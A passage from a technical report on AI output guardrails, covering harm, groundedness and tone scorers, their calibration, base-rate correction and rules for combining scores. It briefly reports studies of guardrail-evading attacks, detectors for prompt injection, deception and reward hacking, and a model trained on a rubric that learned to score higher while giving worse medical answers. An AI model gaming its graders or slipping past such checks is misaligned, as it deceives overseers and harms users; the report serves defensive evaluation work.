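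Running several models takes more memory than running one, and each model has to process the whole conversation. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) used one model to check both harm and groundedness, which developers had until then treated as separate problems. Three people labelled each of 7,000 pairs of requests and answers for harm. The researchers then had the annotators label 1,000 more examples, chosen because an early version of the model gave them the closest probabilities for "yes" and "no". They also generated synthetic examples of attacks and of answers that retrieved documents don't support. The finished model had an AUROC of 0.871 on harm benchmarks and 0.854 on benchmarks of unsupported or irrelevant content.

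Adding groundedness checks doesn't seem to have made Granite Guardian poor at detecting harm. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that versions of the model took six of the top ten places on GuardBench, an independent test of harm classifiers.

A single model may still need a separate call for each criterion. In IBM's examples, each call specifies one criterion, such as groundedness, and the model answers yes or no. An operator with three criteria would call the same model three times, so using one model mainly reduces memory use and upkeep. In version 4.1, the criterion comes after the conversation, so a server could process the conversation once, store the result and reuse it for each criterion, if every criterion needs the same material.

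Granite Guardian 4.1 came out in April 2026. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* calls it a direct replacement for version 3.3, with additional definitions of risk. According to *Granite Guardian 4.1*, a page from Ollama, a service for running models locally, the model's F1 on harm was 0.79, slightly below version 3.3's 0.81. On LLM-AggreFact, the main groundedness benchmark, its balanced accuracy was 76.0%, about three points below the best systems of November 2026. Having the model write out its reasoning first raised this only to 76.4%, which would rarely justify the extra delay. The new version improved most at checking several custom instructions at once, where balanced accuracy rose from 45.8% to 84.4%.

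A fall of 0.02 in F1 is small and may be partly noise, but it shows a disadvantage of sharing a model. An operator who wants the new version's better instruction checking and the old version's harm score has to run both, which loses much of the saving. A new version can also change what a given score means on every criterion, so the operator has to recheck all the thresholds at once.

### Many questions in a single call

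Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, takes one text and a list of questions and returns a probability for each answer without generating text. Questions can be yes-or-no, multiple choice, or ratings on an ordered scale, and Jev answers each one independently. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) sent it an average of 11.4 questions per call, and the median call took 0.31 seconds.

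The study covers ten types of failure:

- sycophancy
- compliance with harmful requests
- deception
- prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it reads
- hallucination
- privacy violations
- social bias
- reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way it is graded
- concealed uncertainty
- power seeking

Guo and colleagues used 44 existing benchmarks and collected 7,193 items from five small open models. They asked a general question built from a template, such as whether a reply shifted toward the user's stated belief. Across the 31 benchmarks that had enough examples and suited a yes-or-no question, Jev's median AUROC was 0.886. On 25 of the 31, Jev beat both a classifier based on text length and one based on words and letter sequences, even though the word-based classifier had trained on the benchmark's own labels.

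Most of the labels came from automatic rules or other language models, which makes the result somewhat less certain. The median was 0.872 on the eight benchmarks whose labels Guo and colleagues could validate, compared with 0.949 on the 20 with unvalidated labels. On a set of human-labeled answers to forbidden requests, Jev agreed with people about as well as a GPT-4o-mini judge did (Cohen's kappa was 0.809 for Jev and 0.811 for the judge). The benchmarks don't cover rudeness or preachiness, so Jev's accuracy on those tone faults is unknown.

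On 19 benchmarks that normally use a paid language model as the judge, one pass with Jev cost $0.30, compared with $18.96 for the judges. Some of those judges were expensive models, but Jev was still 12 times cheaper when Guo and colleagues priced every judge at GPT-4o-mini's low rate and asked Jev only the general question.

A scorer's probabilities contain more information than its yes-or-no verdicts. On ten benchmarks, Guo and colleagues turned each of Jev's answers into a yes or no before combining them. This did worse than the best direct question on nine of the ten, with a median loss of 0.137 in AUROC. A guardrail should therefore combine the probabilities first and apply thresholds afterward.

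A single call also has the drawback that every question gets the same material. Retrieved documents can flip the verdict on the harm question, so an operator who wants to keep them out of it has to make a second call.

### The halo effect

In psychology, the "halo effect" is a rater's tendency to let an impression of one quality influence ratings of others. In a guardrail, a factual scorer might give a higher score to a confident, friendly answer, or a harm scorer might mark down a rude one. Few studies seem to have measured this effect directly between harm, truth and tone, but several experiments found something close to it.

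Guo and colleagues found that truth affected a score for sycophancy. They took 150 answers to questions on which the user had stated an opinion, and labelled an answer sycophantic if it had moved toward that opinion. Jev's AUROC on these labels was 0.712, but it fell to 0.288, which is worse than guessing, when they also gave Jev the correct answer to each question. Jev was evidently scoring whether the answer was wrong, although it had been asked about sycophancy. Many wrong answers weren't sycophantic, because the small model that wrote them had been wrong on 44 of 50 questions even when the user expressed no opinion. Only 15 of the 150 answers were sycophantic, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the fall is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

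A harmful request can also affect the score of a harmless answer. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, gave three versions of Llama Guard 100 safe and 100 unsafe requests, each with a blank space in place of the answer, which can't be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank answer an average 63% probability of being safe after a safe request, but only 16% after an unsafe one. The two earlier versions behaved similarly. A scorer needs the request to interpret the answer, as in the warfarin example, but here the verdict depended on the request alone.

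*Safety Reconstructed* measured how often this kind of leakage changed a guard model's decision about an answer. The decision changed in about 30% of cases for WildGuard and several other models, and in 6% for the study's own model. Models with separate instructions for judging requests and answers mostly avoided the problem. This suggests each criterion should have its own clearly worded question, even if one model answers them all.

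Using separate models reduces the risk of a halo effect but doesn't remove it. Each model still takes the whole answer as input, and its training labels may come from people who marked rude answers as less accurate. An operator can test for this with matched pairs, made by rewriting a set of correct answers rudely without changing any facts. The factual scores should hardly change. If they fall, the guardrail will penalise rudeness in both the tone score and the factual score.

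### Checking an answer while the model is writing it

Most assistants display an answer as they write it. If the guardrail can only score a complete answer, the user has to wait until the whole answer is written before seeing any of it. A streaming guardrail scores each new token together with everything before it, and can stop the answer partway.

This works for some kinds of harm, because a slur or the first step of a bomb recipe is already harmful when it appears. But the words that make a passage acceptable may come later. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a streaming guardrail that may stop at the word "overdose" in "how to overdose", although the passage is about preventing overdoses.

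*Safety Reconstructed* gave several guard models each request a tenth at a time. The scores of ordinary guard models often jumped from low to nearly certain when a suspicious phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, and the position of the phrase could change the verdict. A guardrail that uses such a score acts on the phrase before it has the context.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect on over-refusal with four sets of sensitive but harmless requests. The table compares two 0.6-billion-parameter guard models from the same family, one for whole answers and one for streaming. It also includes a larger streaming model and *FreoStream*'s own system. GPT-4o wrote the answers. The last column gives the share of disguised harmful requests for which a harmful answer got past the guardrail.

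| Guardrail | Harmless requests refused | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole answer, 0.6 billion parameters | 17.1% | 30.3% |
| Streaming, 0.6 billion parameters | 28.4% | 17.2% |
| Streaming, 8 billion parameters | 11.4% | 24.0% |
| *FreoStream*: streaming with a second look | 7.2% | 12.5% |

At the same size, the streaming model refused many more harmless requests but stopped more attacks, so part of the difference may be that it is stricter. The *FreoStream* system starts from the small streaming model. When that model flags a token, a second check predicts how the answer will continue, reasons about the whole and gives its own verdict. The guardrail stops the answer only if both checks classify it as unsafe. Without the second check, the same system refused 28.7% of the harmless requests and let through 12.0% of the attacks, so the second check removed most of the false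 alarms with almost no loss of safety. The answering model keeps writing during the second check, so if the assistant displays each word immediately, the user may read some text that the guardrail then blocks.

A factual scorer has to wait longer, because the rest of a sentence can change whether a claim is true. "Ibuprofen is safe to take" is true for most people. Adding "with warfarin" makes it false, and adding "only if your doctor has agreed" makes it acceptable again. A factual check should usually wait until at least the end of the sentence, and even then the next sentence may correct the claim. Many tone faults take even longer to detect, because a sympathetic opening may lead to either agreement or a correction.

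A guardrail can let the user start reading sooner by checking and releasing an answer one sentence at a time. Suppose an answer has ten sentences, each of which takes half a second to write and 0.3 seconds to check. If the guardrail waits for the whole answer and then checks all the sentences in parallel, the user sees nothing for 5.3 seconds. If it checks each sentence while the model writes the next, the first sentence appears after 0.8 seconds and the last still appears after 5.3 seconds. This saves less time when the check involves a web search, which can take longer than writing the sentence. If the guardrail finds an error in the last sentence, the user will already have read the other nine.

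### Measuring and correcting overconfidence

Whichever models produce the scores, they are comparable only if they are calibrated. Liu and colleagues measure this with a common version of the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by how confident the model is in its verdict:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|.

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, N is the total number of answers, accuracyₘ is the share of correct verdicts in the group, and confidenceₘ is the average probability the model assigned to its verdicts. An answer with a harm score of 0.1 has a confidence of 0.9, because the model assigns a 90% probability to "safe".

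This version can hide errors that matter to a guardrail. Suppose half the answers score 0.9 for harm and 80% of them are harmful, while the other half score 0.1 and none are. The model overstates the risk by 0.1 in both halves. But its verdicts are right 80% of the time in the first half and 100% in the second, which averages to 90% and matches its stated confidence of 90%, so the formula gives an ECE of 0. Grouping the answers by harm score instead, as in the example at the start of the report, gives an ECE of 0.1.

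Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found that most were overconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts a confidence of 90–100%. WildGuard had this problem even when it classified requests well. On requests that used tricks to get past safeguards, its F1 was 92.8%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 34.9%.

Calibration also depended on which model wrote the answers. On one set of attacks, Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% for answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% for answers from Solar. Some of these subsets were small, but an operator who changes the answering model should still recheck the harm scorer's calibration.

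Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. If z is the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe", the corrected score is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T)).

T is a positive number called the temperature. A T above 1 moves every score toward 0.5. With T = 2, for example, 0.98 becomes 0.88 and 0.40 becomes 0.45. The scores keep their order and none crosses 0.5, so AUROC and any verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. The developer chooses the T that best fits the scores to a set of labelled examples.

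Contextual calibration needs no labeled examples. The developer gives the guard model a blank input, notes the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", and divides later probabilities by them to remove the model's built-in bias. The table shows the average ECE of the nine models on four sets of answers. Liu and colleagues chose the temperature using XSTest, a separate, fairly small set of requests.

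| Guard model | No correction | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MD-Judge | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |
| HarmBench (Mistral version) | 17.8% | 14.6% | 26.5% |
| WildGuard | 18.8% | 18.3% | 20.8% |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 19.4% | 18.9% | 20.0% |
| Llama Guard | 22.7% | 19.4% | 19.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 23.2% | 20.5% | 30.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% |
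| Aegis Guard, defensive | 26.1% | 24.2% | 19.0% |
| HarmBench (Llama version) | 28.0% | 26.2% | 38.4% |

Temperature scaling helped eight of the nine models, but only by 0.5 to 3.3 points, and it made the best-calibrated model worse. Contextual calibration made seven of the nine worse, but on requests it lowered the average ECE of five models out of six. A temperature chosen on the operator's own traffic would probably work better than one chosen on XSTest, but a single temperature can't correct a scorer whose errors differ from dataset to dataset.

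Another approach is to build a better-calibrated scorer. The model in *Safety Reconstructed* (September 2026) hides some of the words in an answer and estimates how likely those words are if the answer is safe and if it is unsafe, instead of predicting a verdict directly. The score depends on the difference between the two estimates, so it uses evidence from the whole text and not only from the most suspicious phrase. By default, the model repeats this with three random selections of hidden words for each label. Its average ECE was 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, and it made fewer errors with a confidence above 90%. Its average F1 was also slightly higher, at 84.9 versus 82.8, although Qwen3Guard was better at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones. Liu and colleagues' averages cover most of the same datasets but also several others, so comparing the two studies doesn't reliably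 measure progress since 2024.

### Why a pooled result can mislead

In the Jev study, Guo and colleagues found an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.047 when they pooled the benchmarks, but the median within single benchmarks was 0.168. Pooling had cancelled out errors in opposite directions. For example, suppose two equally large sets contain only answers scored 0.3, and 10% are faulty in one set and 50% in the other. Overall, 30% are faulty, so the score looks perfectly calibrated even though it is off by 0.2 in each set.

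Part of the 0.168 is due to chance, because with only a few hundred answers in ten groups, the observed frequencies would differ a little from the stated probabilities even if the scorer were perfect. Guo and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated scorer on the same benchmarks and got a median ECE of 0.074. Jev's figure was more than twice that, and on 24 of the 31 benchmarks its ECE was higher than chance could easily explain.

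The main cause was that Jev's average score didn't follow the base rate, missing it by a median of 0.125. Calibration was best for compliance with harmful requests (ECE 0.040) and worst for social bias (ECE 0.546), because about 90% of the social bias items had the fault but their average score was only 0.35. The same score from the same model in the same call can therefore mean very different things for two kinds of fault.

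Jev's scores were still useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. When Guo and colleagues kept only the half of decisions whose scores were furthest from 0.5, median accuracy rose from 79% to 93%.

### When the base rate changes

A scorer can be perfectly calibrated on test data and badly wrong in live traffic, because faults are usually much rarer there. If only the base rate has changed, you can correct the score with odds, which are the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault:

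new odds = old odds × (base-rate odds in live traffic / base-rate odds in the test data).

Take a score of 0.60 from a scorer calibrated on data in which 20% of the answers are faulty. The old odds are 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. The base-rate odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 in the test data and, if 1% of live answers are faulty, 0.01 / 0.99 = 0.0101 in live traffic. The new odds are

1.5 × 0.0101 / 0.25 = 0.061,

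which is a probability of about 0.06. An answer that seemed more likely than not to be faulty is in fact 94% likely to be acceptable. To mean a 50% chance of a fault in this traffic, the original score would have to be about 0.96.

Correcting scores for how common each fault is matters even more when a guardrail compares scores for different faults. Suppose a falsehood scorer and a harassment scorer are both calibrated on test sets with 20% faulty answers, and both give 0.60. At the rates OpenAI reported, 4.8% for major falsehoods and 8.6 per 100,000 for harassment, a score of 0.60 means a 23% chance of a falsehood but only about a 0.05% chance of harassment. The falsehood is more than 400 times as likely, although the uncorrected scores are equal.

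The correction assumes that faulty answers in live traffic resemble those in the test data, and that acceptable answers do too. Test sets often contain deliberately difficult or blatant examples, so this will be only roughly true. Temperature scaling can't replace the correction, because it moves high and low scores toward the middle, while a lower base rate should move all of them down. The scores in *Safety Reconstructed* also need the correction despite their good calibration, because their formula assumes that half of all texts are unsafe.

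The operator also needs to know the live base rate, which normally means labelling a sample of answers. One method estimates it without labels, by starting with a guess, correcting all the scores for that base rate, taking the average corrected score as the new guess, and repeating until the guess stops changing. When Guo and colleagues tried this on Jev, median F1 fell from 0.706 to 0.571 with a starting guess of 50%, and to 0.690 with a starting guess of 34%, Jev's average score. The method works only if the scorer's errors come from a simple change in the base rate, and Jev's evidently did not.

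Setting the threshold with a few labelled items helped more. When Guo and colleagues used ten labelled items per benchmark, median F1 rose from 0.706 to 0.793. With about half of each benchmark's items, it reached 0.822. Most of the gain came from four benchmarks on which Jev ranked the items well but gave nearly all of them low scores. But on the eight benchmarks with validated labels, setting the threshold with ten items lowered F1 by 0.025.

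Ten labels would also be too few for most live traffic. Faults were common in most of the benchmarks, so ten random items usually included several. If 1% of answers are faulty, there is a 90% chance that ten random answers contain no fault, and the operator would have to label about 1,000 to find ten. The operator can find faults with fewer labels by labeling mostly high-scoring answers, but then has to correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the base rate.

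### Aligning thresholds

An operator without enough labels to calibrate every scorer can at least align their thresholds. Hassan and colleagues need this because they train each copy of their classifier on different data, so a score of 0.5 doesn't have the same meaning for all of them. For each copy, they find the threshold τ that gives the best F1 on held-out examples and shift the scores so that this threshold lands on 0.5:

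p′ = p − τ + 0.5.

Suppose one copy has a threshold of 0.30 and gives a request 0.40, while another has a threshold of 0.60 and gives it 0.55. The raw scores average 0.475, which is below 0.5, so the request is not flagged. Shifting each copy's scores to put its threshold at 0.5 changes them to 0.60 and 0.45, and the request is flagged because their average is 0.525. The first copy's 0.40 should count as a warning because it is above that copy's own threshold.

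The shifted scores aren't probabilities, since with a threshold of 0.80 they run from −0.30 to 0.70. A shifted 0.6 from one scorer may also be much stronger evidence than a shifted 0.6 from another. This is tolerable when all the scorers detect the same thing, as Hassan and colleagues' do. For harm and tone, the shifted scores would show only whether each original score is above or below its threshold, not how likely either fault is.

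### Changing the wording of the question

When a language model does the scoring, its instructions can also affect the scores. In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, Zhang and Li (2026) asked eight models to rate, from 0 to 3, how well 3,498 passages answered search queries. They kept the rating rules the same and varied only the tone of the surrounding request, from rude to extremely polite.

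The prompt's tone clearly affected one judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash. With neutral wording, its ratings averaged 0.54 points higher than people's. Both rude and very polite wording made it stricter, and its agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.43 to 0.48. Zhang and Li attribute the higher agreement to this strictness, which happened to bring the model's ratings closer to people's, and not to better judgment. With more lenient human raters, the same change could have lowered agreement. Most of the other judges changed little, though one polite wording lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's agreement from 0.45 to 0.27. The rude versions also included an instruction not to give explanations, so tone wasn't the only difference.

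The order of the passages was much more stable than the ratings. No change of tone moved a judge's average by more than 0.011 on a standard 0-to-1 measure of ranking quality.

In the Jev study, questions that described the exact behaviour in each benchmark raised AUROC by a median of only 0.006 over the general question, and the true difference could be zero. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same when a scorer becomes stricter or more lenient. Guo and colleagues' F1 figures suggest that Jev's scores did shift. At a threshold of 0.5, the average F1 was 0.61 for the general question and 0.70 for direct questions about the specific behaviour. With a threshold fitted to each question, the averages were almost equal, at 0.76 and 0.77. The averages don't cover quite the same tests, but the pattern matches Zhang and Li's result. An operator who edits a scorer's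 instructions should therefore choose its threshold again, even if its AUROC hasn't changed.

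## Combining the scores into one decision

Once the scores are calibrated, a guardrail has a probability for each kind of fault, but it still has to decide whether to deliver the answer. Operators and researchers use six main kinds of combination rule:

| Rule | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any score is high | Give each score its own threshold and act if any score crosses it | One fault is enough to justify acting |
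| Weighted average | Multiply each score by a weight, add the results and apply one threshold | A good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another |
| Product | Multiply the probabilities that each fault is absent | The faults are independent and equally serious |
| Priority order | Check the criteria in order of importance and act on the first one that fails | Nothing lower in the order can make up for a failure higher up |
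| Expected cost | Multiply each probability by the cost of that fault and add the results | The probabilities are calibrated, and all the costs fit on one scale |
| Learned combination | Fit the weights to examples that people have labelled or ranked | New answers will resemble the examples |

The rules can disagree completely, as in this example of three drafts with invented scores. Draft A is a friendly history of aspirin with some doubtful dates. Draft B gives accurate information about overdoses to a user who may be at risk. Draft C is the curt reply to the warfarin question, "No. Read the leaflet."

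| | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probability of harm | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Probability of falsehood | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Probability of a tone fault | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Equal average | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Highest score | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Probability of no fault (product) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Expected cost | 10.05 | 31.05 | 7.60 |

The average, the highest score and the product all rank C worst and B best, although C is probably just rude and B has a 30% chance of doing harm. The last row weights each probability by how bad the outcome is assumed to be, with 100 for a harmful answer, 20 for a false one and 1 for a rude one. For draft B, that gives 0.30 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 + 0.05 × 1 = 31.05. This reverses the whole ranking, making C the best draft and B the worst.

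### Flag if any score is high

Several commercial products use this rule. AWS's Bedrock Guardrails service checks each answer against every policy the operator has set up. If the answer violates one, the service replaces the answer with a prepared message or masks the sensitive part. In OpenAI's library of guardrails, the *Hallucination Detection* check for unsupported claims has its own threshold, which is 0.7 in the example configuration.

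Separate thresholds let an operator account for how serious each fault is. If every threshold is 0.5, the rule flags only draft C. With thresholds of 0.10 for harm, 0.50 for falsehood and 0.80 for tone, it flags only draft B. The rule still does not combine risks across criteria. An answer that scores 0.09, 0.49 and 0.79 passes all three checks, but its expected cost is 19.59, almost twice that of draft A.

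False alarms build up too. Suppose the harm scorer wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers, the falsehood scorer 5% and the tone scorer 3%. If their errors are independent, the share of acceptable answers that at least one of them flags is

1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.097, or 9.7%.

If the errors aren't independent, the total can range from 5%, if the falsehood scorer also flags every acceptable answer that the other two flag, to 10%, if no two scorers flag the same acceptable answer. Independence is close to the worst case, and the scorers' errors would have to overlap heavily to bring the total down much.

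When one scorer's flag is enough to flag an answer, adding scorers quickly increases the share of acceptable answers flagged. If an operator ran a separate scorer for each of SingGuard's 27 categories, and each independently flagged 1% of acceptable answers, the guardrail would flag about 24% of them.

The operator can keep the total false-alarm rate within a limit by setting the thresholds so that the separate rates add up to no more than that limit. This works however the errors overlap. With a limit of 3%, for example, the operator might allow 2% for harm, 0.7% for falsehood and 0.3% for tone. The higher thresholds will cause more misses, so it makes sense to give the largest share to the fault whose misses are most serious.

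AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode", which records what the guardrail would flag without changing any answers. An operator can use it to measure the combined false-alarm rate on real traffic before blocking anything.

Voting produces far fewer false alarms than blocking an answer whenever any one scorer flags it. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) calls an answer unsafe when at least two of three guard models flag it. If each model independently flags 5% of acceptable answers by mistake, this rule wrongly blocks 0.7% of them, compared with 14.3% if one flag is enough. But voting suits scorers that all check for the same problem, as these three models do for harm. If a guardrail took a vote among scorers for harm, falsehood and tone, a dangerous answer that was true and polite would get only one vote against it and pass.

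### What a weighted average can hide

LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to language models, offers a guardrail based on a weighted average. LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge* gives an example in which a second model scores an answer from 0 to 100 for tone and for helpfulness, which includes correctness. Helpfulness has a weight of 60 and tone 40, and the guardrail blocks any answer with an overall score below 80.

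An answer with full marks for tone needs only 67 for helpfulness and correctness to pass. A fully helpful and correct answer that scores 45 for tone gets 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 45 = 78, so the guardrail blocks it. Draft C could easily fail this way. Under these weights, a complete failure of tone is two-thirds as bad as a complete failure of helpfulness and correctness, which few operators would accept for medical questions.

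A weighted average can let a harmful answer pass if it scores well on other measures. The default weights in Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails* are 50 for harmlessness, 30 for following instructions and 20 for relevance, with a pass threshold of 70 to 75. If the overall score is a weighted average, as these weights suggest, an answer with full marks for relevance and following instructions can pass with a harmlessness score of only 40 to 50. Operators can change the weights, and Cloudera also offers separate content filters, so the average may not be the only protection.

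Averaging also has a problem when a score is missing. If LiteLLM's judge fails or returns unreadable output, the guardrail logs a warning and delivers the answer. That may be reasonable for a tone check, but an operator might want a failed harm check to block the answer.

#### Training a model on the average

The effect is much stronger when developers train a model to raise its weighted average, because the model can learn to gain points wherever that is easiest. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied this with medical questions. A judge model checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the weighted sum of its verdicts was the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to write high-scoring answers.

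After training, a 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria like those used in training. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physicians' separate criteria for whether an answer makes the right decision for the user. Its answers also became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury a referral in verbose text.

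The study then kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how it combined them. It sorted them into groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss. A fuller version, which also withheld credit for mistakes such as delaying urgent care, raised the physicians' score to 36.8 and the other score to 35.0. The physicians' score was still well below the untrained model's, so the combination rule was only part of the problem.

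A guardrail that only blocks answers doesn't train the assistant to write long, agreeable answers that miss the main point. But there will be some pressure towards such answers if the guardrail picks the draft with the highest average score, or if developers train the assistant to pass the check.

#### Equal weights and unequal influence

Scores with the same weight can differ in their influence on the decision. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure a scorer's reward gain, which is its average score for answers that meet a criterion minus its average for answers that don't. A criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by its gain.

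Suppose a harm scorer averages 0.90 on harmful answers and 0.10 on harmless ones, a difference of 0.80. A tone scorer averages 0.60 on rude answers and 0.40 on polite ones, a difference of 0.20. If the two scores are added with equal weights, the harm scorer has four times as much influence on the total.

Fan and colleagues tried to correct for unequal gains by using the correct labels to rescale every criterion's scores to the same gain, but this usually made the results worse. In the main example, the average ranked all the answers correctly in 70.3% of groups on one dataset, down from 75.3%, and in 12.4% on another, down from 14.9%. Rescaling magnifies noise as well as useful information. Raising the tone scorer's gain to 1, for example, would multiply its random errors by five. A small gain may also be appropriate, since a scorer that can hardly tell rude answers from polite ones shouldn't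 have much influence.

Turning each score into a yes or no before averaging lowered the share far more on the first dataset, to 31.4%. This method creates many ties, and it also did worse in Guo and colleagues' tests of Jev. Fan and colleagues got their best results by limiting how far any one criterion could separate two answers.

#### How much the weights matter

There is some evidence that the exact weights matter little. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria fixed and compared four ways of weighting and grouping them. Accuracy at picking the better of two answers ranged from 72.2% to 73.2% with one judge model and from 71.3% to 73.3% with another.

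This doesn't contradict the medical study, because all four methods seem to have let good scores make up for bad ones. The medical study changed that assumption and also trained a model on the result. In many pairs, one answer is probably better on almost every criterion, so any sensible set of weights will choose it. The weights matter most for drafts like A, B and C, each of which is bad in a different way.

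### Products and priority orders

Multiplying the scores penalises an answer that does badly on any criterion, however well it does on the others. OpenAI has multiplied scores for helpfulness and safety in training, as the next section describes. If a guardrail scores the probability that each fault is absent, the product is the probability that the answer has none of them. But this is true only if the faults are independent, and multiplying treats rudeness as seriously as danger.

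A priority order prevents a high score on one criterion from making up for a low score on another. Government economists have long had to decide whether to allow such trade-offs when comparing policies. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, written for the British civil service, says that some methods suit cases where they aren't acceptable. It adds that a method based on weights can partly solve the problem by setting an absolute minimum for each criterion and removing any option that falls below one.

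AI developers use similar combinations. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) starts with a weighted sum but sets the content score to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) averages scores for the helpfulness, authority and timeliness of a web page that a research assistant might cite. A malicious page gets the minimum score whatever its average.

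A strict priority order can be too rigid because any difference in the first score settles the decision. If harm comes first, draft A beats draft C because its harm score is 0.02 and C's is 0.05, even though A is four times as likely to be false. Thresholds let the guardrail ignore such small differences. With thresholds of 0.10 for harm, 0.25 for falsehood and 0.50 for tone, it flags B for harm, A for falsehood and C for tone.

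With the same thresholds, the rule "flag if any score is high" would flag the same three drafts. The priority order matters when an answer has two faults, because it determines which fault the guardrail deals with. If an answer is both dangerous and rude, softening its tone would be the wrong response.

### Expected cost

The expected cost of delivering an answer is

expected cost = c_harm × p_harm + c_false × p_false + c_tone × p_tone,

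where each p is the probability of a fault and each c is its cost. Mathematically, this is a weighted sum like LiteLLM's, but the weights have a definite meaning. With costs of 100, 20 and 1, harm has 83% of the total weight, falsehood 17% and tone less than 1%. Perfect manners can reduce the expected cost by at most 1 point, so they can't hide a serious risk of harm.

The costs don't have to be exact. Changing one at a time shows how far each can move before the ranking changes:

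- Draft B remains the worst as long as harm costs more than 25.
- Draft C remains the best until a tone fault costs more than about 5.5 or harm costs more than about 180.
- Draft A overtakes C if the cost of a falsehood falls below about 12.

An operator who is unsure whether harm should cost 50 or 150 would therefore rank these three drafts the same way with either number.

The probabilities can matter more than the losses. If draft C's true probability of harm is 0.08 instead of 0.05, its expected loss rises from 7.60 to 10.60, and A becomes the better draft. Even if C were certain to be rude, its expected loss would rise only to 8.00. An error in the harm score counts 100 times as much as the same error in the tone score, so most of the effort should go into calibrating the harm scorer and correcting its scores for the base rate.

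#### Who sets the costs

The company that runs the guardrail usually sets the costs or accepts the weights that came with the software. In *MultiRisk*, Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2026) leave the costs to the "provider", the entity that controls the system. They suggest using economic values where available and scores from a judge model otherwise. In their example, refusing to answer has a higher cost than adding a warning because it inconveniences users and may make them leave.

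The same answer can affect a provider and a user very differently. If a user bleeds after following bad advice about ibuprofen, the provider may never find out, but a refusal shows up directly in its figures for complaints and lost customers. A provider that counts only what is easy to measure will therefore tend to give harm too little weight.

Users also differ. A pharmacist may prefer draft C's bluntness, while an anxious patient may stop reading because of it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) points out that no single default personality can suit all of the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week at the time. An operator could set different penalties for different groups, but would first need to know which group a user belongs to.

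In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) assume that the relevant stakeholders have already agreed what counts as unsafe and how the model should respond. This is a reasonable limit for a technical paper, but an operator still has to discuss these questions and decide whether to include doctors, patients or only its own staff.

### When one mistake counts twice

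In the warfarin draft, the answer is harmful because it is false, so the harm and falsehood scores partly measure the same mistake. Suppose such a draft has a 0.40 probability of being false and a 0.30 probability of being harmful, and it can be harmful only if it is false. The usual sum, leaving out tone, is

0.30 × 100 + 0.40 × 20 = 38.

The total of 38 is correct if the cost of 20 covers the loss of trust from any false answer and the cost of 100 covers only the additional injury, because expected costs can be added even when the faults are linked. But if 100 already covers everything that follows from a harmful falsehood, 38 counts the mistake twice. The cost of 20 should then apply only to the 0.10 probability that the answer is false but harmless, which gives a total of 0.30 × 100 + 0.10 × 20 = 32.

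Multiplying the scores has a worse problem because it assumes that harm and falsehood are independent. It gives a 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 probability that the draft is neither harmful nor false. The correct probability is 0.60, since this draft can't be harmful if it is true.

Scorers often overlap unintentionally. WildGuard, one of the guard models in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, includes misinformation in its harm categories, so a false answer can raise both the harm score and the falsehood score. A tone score that includes overstatement also uses the probability of falsehood. The operator can reduce the overlap by removing misinformation from the harm policy or by defining the penalty for each fault as only what that fault adds to the others.

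Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, deal with overlap by recording which criteria depend on others. For example, a penalty for leaving out a medical caution should apply only if the answer gives medical advice, and credit for using evidence well should shrink if the facts are wrong. If criterion i depends on criterion j, its adjusted probability is

q_i = p_i × (q_j + (1 − q_j) × λ),

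where p_i is the original score, q_j is the adjusted probability that criterion j holds, and λ is the share of the credit that remains if it doesn't. Lv and colleagues set λ at 0.6 for a weak dependence, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a criterion that otherwise doesn't apply.

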